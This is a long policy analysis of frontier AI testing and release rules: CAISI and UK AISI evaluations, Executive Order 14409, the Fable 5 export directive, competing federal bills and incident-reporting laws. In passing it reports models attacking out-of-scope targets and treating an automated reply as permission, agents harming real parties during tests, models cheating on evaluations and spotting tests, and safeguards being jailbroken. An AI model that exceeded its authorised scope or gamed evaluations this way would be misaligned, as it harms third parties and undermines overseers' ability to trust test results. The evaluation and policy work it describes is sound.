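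If a trusted partner such as a bank gets the model three weeks before criminals do, it can use the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems. It also gets a head start on its competitors. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners, so outsiders can't tell whether a company deserved its place. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. It also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, and proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they would be less independent of the NSA, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of.

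### The unpublished framework

An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days and made the review mandatory, according to TNW, a technology news site. On 4 August 2026, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft of the voluntary version, according to Forlini. The White House completed it that month but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

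Three days after the meeting, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked for the complete text within 20 business days. The group also asked which companies were taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority. It asked four agencies to speed up their responses because, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), new models were already going through the secret process. The group sued on 1 September. By then, neither the Treasury nor the Commerce bureau concerned had acknowledged the request, according to a declaration the group filed in court (Protect Democracy, 2026).

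The White House science office then produced 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved: Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer. In mid-September, Protect Democracy's lawyer expected to agree soon on a schedule for further releases.

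The public therefore knows the outline in the order and a few details from officials and companies. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as applying to models whose developers keep the code private. If that is right, the framework would not cover a powerful model that anyone can download. The public has to rely on the developer or the White House to learn whether a particular model was reviewed, and for how many days.

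### UK AISI's access and publications

UK AISI works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Like CAISI, it often tests unreleased models with their safeguards turned off. UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer. Transformer also noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. These documents may understate CAISI's work, since developers may not disclose findings from classified tests.

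UK AISI published about 40 blog posts between February and October 2026, on subjects ranging from cyberattacks and biological tools to whether models would sabotage safety research. It also publishes a regular report on trends. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. They still bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested.

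CAISI used to publish this kind of work too. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

### What a test consists of

To test a model's hacking ability, UK AISI builds a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model can attack without harming anyone. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Testers give the model access to the network and tell it to attack, then record how many steps it completes before it runs out of tokens.

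In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model had become the first to finish the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and the model lost nothing by setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Weeks later it tested a newer version of the same model, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

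The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with modern security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In results published on 1 December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

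Even this range was easier to attack than a real company's network. It had automated protection but no security team, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems sooner than the testers intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

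A test can also check whether a model attacks targets that nobody asked it to attack. UK AISI ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. The testers gave the model a security task in a simulation where some systems were in scope and others were not, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. They counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that others depend on) against out-of-scope targets. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

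Even after the testers rewrote the instructions to make the scope clearer, GPT-6 Astra occasionally carried out such attacks. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This suggests that a company shouldn't count a request for permission as a safeguard unless a person answers it.

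### Reading the numbers

Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts don't mean that it succeeds 30% of the time. With so few attempts, luck matters a lot. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For small samples, statisticians often use Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 of 10, the formula gives 0.36 ± 0.25, or roughly 11% to 60%. For 6 of 10, it gives 0.57 ± 0.26, or roughly 31% to 83%.

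| Range | Model | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap, so these results alone don't show that the newer one is better or that the two are equal. Fisher's exact test compares them more directly. If the versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, they would differ by at least three about 37% of the time. The institute would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

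Other results can help when a sample is small. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version had failed to do, so the improvement is more likely to be real. The average number of steps completed helps too, because the success rate counts a model that reaches step 31 and one that stops at step 2 equally as failures. The shaded bands in UK AISI's charts of these steps show the range between the worst and best runs, but are easy to misread as confidence intervals. Such a band tends to widen as testers add runs, whereas a confidence interval narrows.

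Even a single institute's count can change. UK AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A later UK AISI post gave 3 of 10, so one run raised the success rate from 20% to 30%.

A model that never fails in testing may still fail in use. If a model fails in 3% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 runs is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so a clean record over 100 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, when no failures are seen. An agent with a 3% failure rate that carries out 10,000 tasks a day would fail about 300 times a day.

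The percentages from the GPT-6 Astra test mean little without the number of runs. If each model had 48 runs, for example, the percentages would correspond to 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The confidence intervals would then be 18% to 43% and 2% to 17%, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. But GPT-5.5, with no attacks in 48 runs, could still have a true rate of about 6%, so it might attack as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

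### How tests mislead

These intervals account only for luck. A test can also give the wrong answer because of how the testers ran it.

Testers may have too little time. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a team running attempts one after another could finish about 16 in 30 days. Running them in parallel helps, but people still have to read what the model did, and they can't build a new range in one month if the last one took five months. Signs of haste in a published report include few runs, unfinished tests and only days between access and release. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before they went offline.

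Elicitation means getting a model to do its best by giving it suitable tools, clear instructions and enough computation. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. UK AISI limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Under the lower limit, that run would have stopped about 3% of the way through and counted as a failure. To interpret a result, readers need to know the token budget and whether performance was still rising when it ran out. On The Last Ones, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens.

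Cost seems a weak reason for a small budget. The median run cost $168, so 42 runs would cost about $7,000, although other models may be more expensive.

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. UK AISI called this the main limitation of its September results. Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that the environment looks simulated, and testers can then compare those runs with the others. But a model may notice without writing it down. Convincing simulations are hard to build. In April 2026 the institute put an agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name. OpenAI expanded its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to acknowledge that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

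Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, for instance if it finds the answer in a file instead of solving the task. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating doesn't show in the score, so someone has to read the record of the model's actions to find it.

The model that reaches customers may also differ from the one that officials tested. Developers keep training a model until shortly before release, and results can differ between two versions with the same name, as they did for Mythos Preview. After the Zero Energy results came out, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. This reply addresses ordinary misuse, but not whether the model's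 underlying ability changed. A report is more useful if it identifies the exact version tested, and careful testers repeat the most important tests on the final version.

The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 may be too narrow. It covers only cyber capability, so passing it is no evidence about other risks, and a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen could stay below the threshold. CAISI's remit is broader. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks it focuses on. Neither the benchmark nor CAISI's remit clearly covers whether a model stays within its instructions, which UK AISI tested in September.

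Testing can itself cause harm. UK AISI found that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one of its cyber challenges. The testers had turned on internet access to imitate a human attacker's conditions and switched off the cyber filters, but hadn't told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, according to OpenAI. At that rate, a team that ran the challenge only ten times would have had about a 43% chance of seeing no unauthorised action. UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which is safer but less like a real attack.

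### CAISI's money and leadership

CAISI has about $15 million to spend this year. Its regular annual funding from Congress is $10 million, the figure the Associated Press gave. Transformer reported that it also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The two comparisons with Britain are consistent because they use different CAISI figures. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and almost six times $15 million is a little under $90 million, so UK AISI probably has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

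That is within the $67 million to $155 million a year that the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed for an enlarged CAISI. The paper also proposed at least $155 million to set it up. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a legal basis, estimated that it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop. Because of House budget rules, the version of his bill that went through committee in June would provide only $20 million.

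The centre also still lacks a permanent director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director for only days in April before the White House removed him, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre, according to a Reuters summary of reporting by the news website The Information. The three officials whom the White House planned to move in October would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. By November, staff were informally reporting to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press.

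CAISI has still released some assessments since the administration ordered a halt to publication in June. One covers GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, and another, done jointly with UK AISI, covers the Chinese model Kimi K3. So the order seems to have mainly affected work on American models. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that outside researchers build on its findings and that companies use them to avoid unsafe Chinese models.

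There are good reasons for some secrecy. If the test questions leak, developers can train their models on them, which makes the scores meaningless. A detailed account of a successful attack would help criminals repeat it, and companies may share more with officials who keep quiet. These reasons apply to test questions, technical details and trade secrets, but not to the rules of the framework or the list of companies taking part, both of which the White House withholds. UK AISI publishes success rates, test conditions and limitations without publishing instructions for an attack.

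The case for bringing CAISI closer to the White House is that its findings have had little influence. White House officials made the decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models this summer, and testers who work with them might be heard before such decisions are made. Supporters also told the Associated Press that the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money. Critics fear that officials will tone down findings that embarrass the industry or the president. That risk is greater while the results stay secret, because outsiders could not tell if a finding had been changed.

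Britain's testers also have a link to their head of government, because UK AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. He received the Zero Energy results before giving a speech on human control of AI on 30 November, and the institute published the results the next day.

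## Deciding whether a model may be released

Testers at CAISI and UK AISI may find that an unreleased model is dangerous, but they can only advise. Stopping a release takes a separate legal power, and American officials have so far improvised one.

### What American officials can do now

A developer that volunteers for a review under Executive Order 14409 may release its model regardless of what the agencies find. The order's disclaimer about licensing also makes it hard for officials to claim that the order gives them the power to approve releases. The White House shelved the earlier 90-day version in May 2026 after lobbying from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026).

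Older statutes are poorly suited to compulsory review of AI models. Ball and Frazier (2026) examined three in *Kicking the Tires* in early May, when such a review was still under discussion. They focused on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden had used for his 2023 reporting rules. One part of the act lets the president make companies prioritise defence contracts, another funds the production of critical goods, and a third lets officials gather information from industry, usually to find weak points in supply chains. Ball and Frazier doubt that a power to inspect a firm's books and records extends to making it hand over a model. They discuss the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934 more briefly, and think courts would probably reject reading either to allow compulsory review. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which has an interest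 in whether the government can require such a review.

Their list didn't include export controls, which the administration used five weeks later.

### The Fable 5 directive

On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, which in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, the directive came about after another company found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and told administration officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. A Wall Street Journal article that Sexton cites traces the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and officials. No systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 to be riskier than other models.

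Sexton doesn't name the statute behind the directive. The usual one for commercial technology is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company exports a particular item. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country also counts as an export. A company that can't check every user's citizenship may have to block everyone, which would explain why Americans lost access to the model too.

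If the directive did rest on this act, it applied the act more broadly than usual, because the Commerce Department has generally treated a foreign customer's use of software on an American server as a service, not an export of the software. Anthropic would still have had trouble challenging the directive, because the act exempts export control decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

The administration had lifted the restrictions by the time Sexton wrote in August. It didn't explain why or say what had changed to make the model safe, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic fixed the jailbreak or settled a dispute.

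Sexton suspects that the order stemmed from the company's earlier falling-out with the Pentagon. He points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and met no such order. He bases the claim of similarity on a comparison of how well the two models write software, which is weak evidence of how easily a criminal could misuse either one. The unequal treatment is still hard to justify without a published test of both models.

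The White House also delayed GPT-5.6 that summer before approving it, so officials have both blocked and delayed American models without a licensing law. It is less clear whether they still do. In December, Hashim and colleagues described approval before release as the administration's current approach, but they didn't name a model that had needed it in the autumn. Because the framework under the order is secret, a release that went ahead on time doesn't show whether it needed approval.

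### Powers in Europe and China

Developers do not need the European Commission's approval to release a model, but the Commission can act against one under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate", which is a looser test.

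The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. If the developer offers commitments that satisfy the Commission, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. A developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts, but it risks a fine if it ignores a request. This process suits a risk that develops over weeks, but it would do little about a model whose parameters the developer has already published, since nobody can recall the copies.

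Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Companies treat acceptance of the filing as permission to launch, and wait for it before releasing a service. The regulator publishes lists of the services whose filings it has accepted.

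The assessment mostly tests what a model says. Under China's 2024 technical standard, the company asks the model at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Forbidden content includes subversion, discrimination and infringement of intellectual property. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking into power stations. The rules also exempt companies that use a model only for their own research or offer it only abroad.

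### Four proposals for a federal rule

According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The fourth proposal, a draft bill from Anthropic, would leave that decision to a judge. Anthropic had circulated the bill privately in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October.

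| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release | On what grounds | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Federal government, by withholding approval | The model lacks approval | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger, judged against federal standards | Survive |
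| Anthropic's draft | Self-certified private evaluators | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm from listed causes | Lose force on frontier risk |

The grounds and the order of events for FRONTIER come from the bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Some of the details may change. Trahan summarised her revision in November, and Broadband Breakfast reported that there was still no bill text a week later.

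Under the July bill, private firms called independent verification organisations would continually assess the largest developers, according to BillTrack50's summary. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee these firms, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* reports that the bill defines catastrophic risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

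The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) uses a milder test for a developer's everyday precautions, defining them as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Sexton mainly objects that the bill doesn't require anyone, public or private, to decide before a release whether the model should go out. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the summer, called the bill a "visibility bill at heart", with an emergency power added.

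MONITOR, Senator Schiff's bill, would instead require approval before any release of an advanced model, so a developer that received no response would have to wait.

Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could refuse a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and models would have to meet government safety standards. In an announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the bill's sponsors describe a separate emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power would apply almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take effect after 18 months, which would be September 2028 if the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

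Anthropic's draft uses the same casualty and damage figures as FRONTIER and California's SB 53. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Chemical weapons aren't on this list. As in FRONTIER, an evaluator would have 72 hours to report. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend one by itself. A directive like the one against Fable 5 would become unlawful.

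The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). A competent government lawyer would raise that harm anyway, but the statute would list only the harms of issuing an order.

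Anthropic had recently favored a stronger government role. On 10 June it proposed a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The directive against Fable 5 came two days later. Hashim reads the October draft as a sign that Anthropic now fears the government more than it fears weak rules, which fits the order of events.

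### Deadlines, lawsuits and state law

The bills differ most in what happens when a review is late. Under FRONTIER, the release goes ahead even if the verifier is late, because it doesn't depend on the verifier's answer. The same is true of Anthropic's draft. Under MONITOR, a late tester holds up the release unless the statute adds a deadline after which approval is automatic. SAFE requires testing before deployment, so a late test would presumably hold up a release too. Hashim and colleagues' comparison gives no deadline for MONITOR or SAFE, and a legislator should want to see one before voting.

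A developer that is refused permission to release a model will go to court. Unless Congress writes a special procedure, the developer would sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. Judges in such cases mostly ask whether the agency acted reasonably on the evidence it had, and don't usually redo its technical judgement. The sponsors of SAFE promise "due process" but don't say in their announcement whether they mean more than this kind of review. The model would normally stay off the market during the lawsuit, and if that took a year, the model would have no commercial value left by the end.

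Anthropic's draft instead requires the government to sue, and the model stays available until the government wins. Federal judges can ordinarily issue a temporary restraining order within days if the danger is urgent enough, so the delay in an emergency could be short if the draft preserves that procedure. The larger obstacle would be proving to a judge with no technical staff that a disaster is imminent.

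The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would override only weaker state rules. Anthropic's draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

That last provision has mattered more since 18 November, when Governor Newsom released recommendations that would let California order a model shut down immediately in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The three congressional bills would probably leave room for such a power. Hashim reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs has since said that the draft's language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the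 company would revise it.

### One finding under every rule

Larkspur, the fictional developer from the filing calendar, plans to release its new model on 1 June 2027. In early May, testers switch off the safeguards and tell the model to take over the control system of a simulated electricity grid. It succeeds in 3 of 10 runs. With the safeguards on, it refuses in all 10. In this example, each proposal is already law and fully in force.

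| Rule | What happens to the release |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Goes ahead, after up to 30 days of government access if Larkspur volunteers |
| US export controls | Officials could stop it, with or without this result |
| EU AI Act | Goes ahead in Europe; the Commission could ask for restrictions later |
| China's filing rules | Waits until the filing clears, if Larkspur offers a public service there; the hacking result matters little |
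| FRONTIER Act | Goes ahead, unless the Commerce Secretary sees an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Waits for approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Stops if the Commerce Secretary finds the danger unacceptable |
| Anthropic's draft | Goes ahead, unless a judge finds an imminent risk of mass harm |

In Europe, Larkspur would also have to explain in its model report why it considers the risk acceptable. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. It wouldn't affect this release, because the bill only counts incidents that happen outside structured testing.

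Applying the American proposals requires turning a test score into an estimate of risk. Suppose 40 criminal groups a year would use the model against a real grid, and real grids are ten times harder to take over than the simulated one. Each attempt then has a 3% chance of success, which gives an average of 1.2 successful attacks a year and about a 70% chance of at least one. If the safeguards stop 95% of these attempts, the average falls to 0.06 and the chance of at least one falls to about 6%.

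These inputs are guesses, and the ten runs narrow down only one of them. Three successes in ten runs give a 95% interval of 11% to 60% for the true success rate in the simulation, which would put the yearly chance with safeguards between about 2% and 11%. Whether the safeguards hold affects that chance more, but ten refusals are weak evidence that they do, because a safeguard that fails a quarter of the time would still produce ten refusals in a row about 6% of the time.

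A judge who takes "imminent" to mean likely and soon would refuse to block Larkspur's model at 6% and might agree to block it at 70%. So under Anthropic's draft, and under FRONTIER's emergency power, the judge's decision depends on how well the safeguards work. If someone finds a jailbreak that works reliably, as happened with Fable 5, the same test score becomes much stronger grounds for an order.

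FRONTIER's comparison of benefits and risks is more permissive. If a successful attack causes $1 billion of damage, a 6% yearly chance of one means $60 million of expected damage a year. Even without safeguards, the expected 1.2 attacks a year would cause $1.2 billion of damage, and a company with $2 billion of revenue could claim that its customers gain more than that. But if an attack causes $100 billion of damage, the 6% chance alone means $6 billion of expected damage a year, which exceeds the company's revenue. Verifiers would therefore need rules about which damage estimates to use, or two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same ten runs.

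Under SAFE, the answer depends on how the regulator writes the standard. If the standard applied to the model without safeguards, any model that completed the task even once might fail. Larkspur would then have to retrain the model, since better filters wouldn't help. If the standard applied to the product as sold, the ten refusals might be enough to pass. That would be too lenient for a model the developer plans to publish for download. MONITOR's regulator would face the same choice each time it considered an approval.

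### The argument over licensing

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023, when safety was high on many governments' agendas. In June 2026 it made a weaker proposal, under which CAISI would conduct compulsory evaluations but could not block a model's release.

Sexton argues for a compulsory rule because companies can abandon a voluntary one at any time. Ball and Frazier reply that the leading developers won't, because none wants the press to report that it skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks. They suggest that CAISI test each model two or three weeks before release. If the test found a serious danger, CISA could draw on an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others repair their systems. This needs no new law and would do some good even if the release went ahead.

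They also argue that cooperating is the best way for companies to prevent compulsory rules. That incentive lasts only as long as Congress seems likely to impose them. It is weakest for a company that is behind its rivals and short of money, which may have the most to gain from skipping a test.

That the president lacks the authority to compel a review is a good argument against requiring one by executive order. It has little force against a statute, because Congress can regulate products sold across state lines. The lack of clear authority didn't protect Anthropic in June, and left the company facing an order with no published criteria.

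Free speech is a harder problem, and a statute doesn't remove it. American courts are most suspicious of laws that require official permission to publish. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that export licensing for encryption source code was an unconstitutional restriction of this kind. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. A developer could argue that a model's parameters are also a kind of publication. The argument seems stronger for a model that anyone can download than for an agent that breaks into computers on a customer's instructions.

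Congress can reduce this risk through the procedure it chooses. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court accepted review before publication only if the censor carried the burden of proof and a court ruled promptly. Anthropic's draft comes close to meeting these conditions because it requires the government to go to a judge. MONITOR would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge, at least if a developer had to wait indefinitely and then sue.

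One objection to review is delay, which companies will feel first. Developers release new models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years over a decision. Sexton gives the example of a sunscreen ingredient that Europeans had used for years before the agency approved it. If half of Larkspur's revenue came from the new model, a 30-day hold would postpone about $80 million of sales, and some customers would go to a competitor.

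There are far fewer frontier models than medicines, though. Khan counts roughly five frontier companies. If each released a major model every two months and each review took 30 days, the government would have two or three reviews under way at any time. CAISI could manage that with several full teams, which it can't afford on its present budget.

To limit delay, OpenAI proposes a deadline after which a developer may release the model if CAISI is late. Khan points out that this review would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has enough staff to keep up with every release. A developer could also use up the time by answering questions slowly. Without a deadline, though, an agency that was short of staff or hostile to a company could block that company's model by doing nothing.

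American merger law deals with both problems. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials ask for more information, the wait is extended until the companies supply it, and generally for another 30 days after that. The officials must then go to court or let the merger proceed. A similar rule for AI models would stop a developer from benefiting from its own delay and make officials defend a refusal to a judge. It would still fail if the agency had too few people to prepare a case in time.

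The Fable 5 affair makes political misuse a practical concern. Sexton concedes that giving the executive branch authority over releases would let this administration or a later one use it for reasons unrelated to safety, but he argues that the White House already has a veto over releases in practice. A law could at least require written findings, equal treatment and an expiry date on each order. Those conditions wouldn't stop an official determined to punish a company, but they would give the company something to cite in court.

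Private verifiers could make the technical judgement somewhat less dependent on the White House, but they would depend on fees from the companies they assess. Anthropic's draft bill would let a developer pay its evaluator directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. An evaluator could still lose next year's contract for being strict. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators under the draft to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits, because nobody licenses them and the Commerce Department could never set standards for their work.

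FRONTIER's licences would help with this, since a verifier that approved everything could lose its licence. But the Commerce Department would grant those licences, and the Commerce Secretary would still decide whether to suspend a model, so a president could still use the department to protect or punish a company.

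## Reporting incidents

A review before release can miss a danger, and some models do damage before any outsider has examined them. Officials then rely on the developer, the victim or an employee to tell them. California has required developers to report certain incidents since January 2026, but the year's two best-known cases probably fell outside the state's definition of an incident.

### What counts as an incident

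California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires reports of a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
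- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Only the last form can occur without harming anyone. If a foreign intelligence service copied an entire unreleased model, the developer would have nothing to report under the first form until someone was hurt.

The report is short and gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports, and developers can amend theirs later.

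New York's RAISE Act uses the same term and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the same definition of catastrophic risk. The insurance publisher IRMI reports that the Act's deadline is much shorter. The table also includes a federal cyber rule that is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

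| Rule | What counts | Who is told | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
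| Both states, urgent cases | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | Discovering the risk |
| Federal cyber rule, not yet in force | Substantial cyber incident at a company in a critical sector | CISA | 72 hours | Reasonably believing that it happened |

The federal rule applies to the company that suffers the incident. It could therefore require a report from a hacked company but not from the developer whose agent did the hacking, unless the agent also compromised the developer's own systems.

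Illinois's requirement to report incidents takes effect on the same day as New York's. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the largest models to report them. Public accounts of the two cases below don't make clear whether the EU requirement applied to either.

### The White House instruction

In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, told AI companies to report incidents. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and called notifying the government and repairing the damage a national security duty, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

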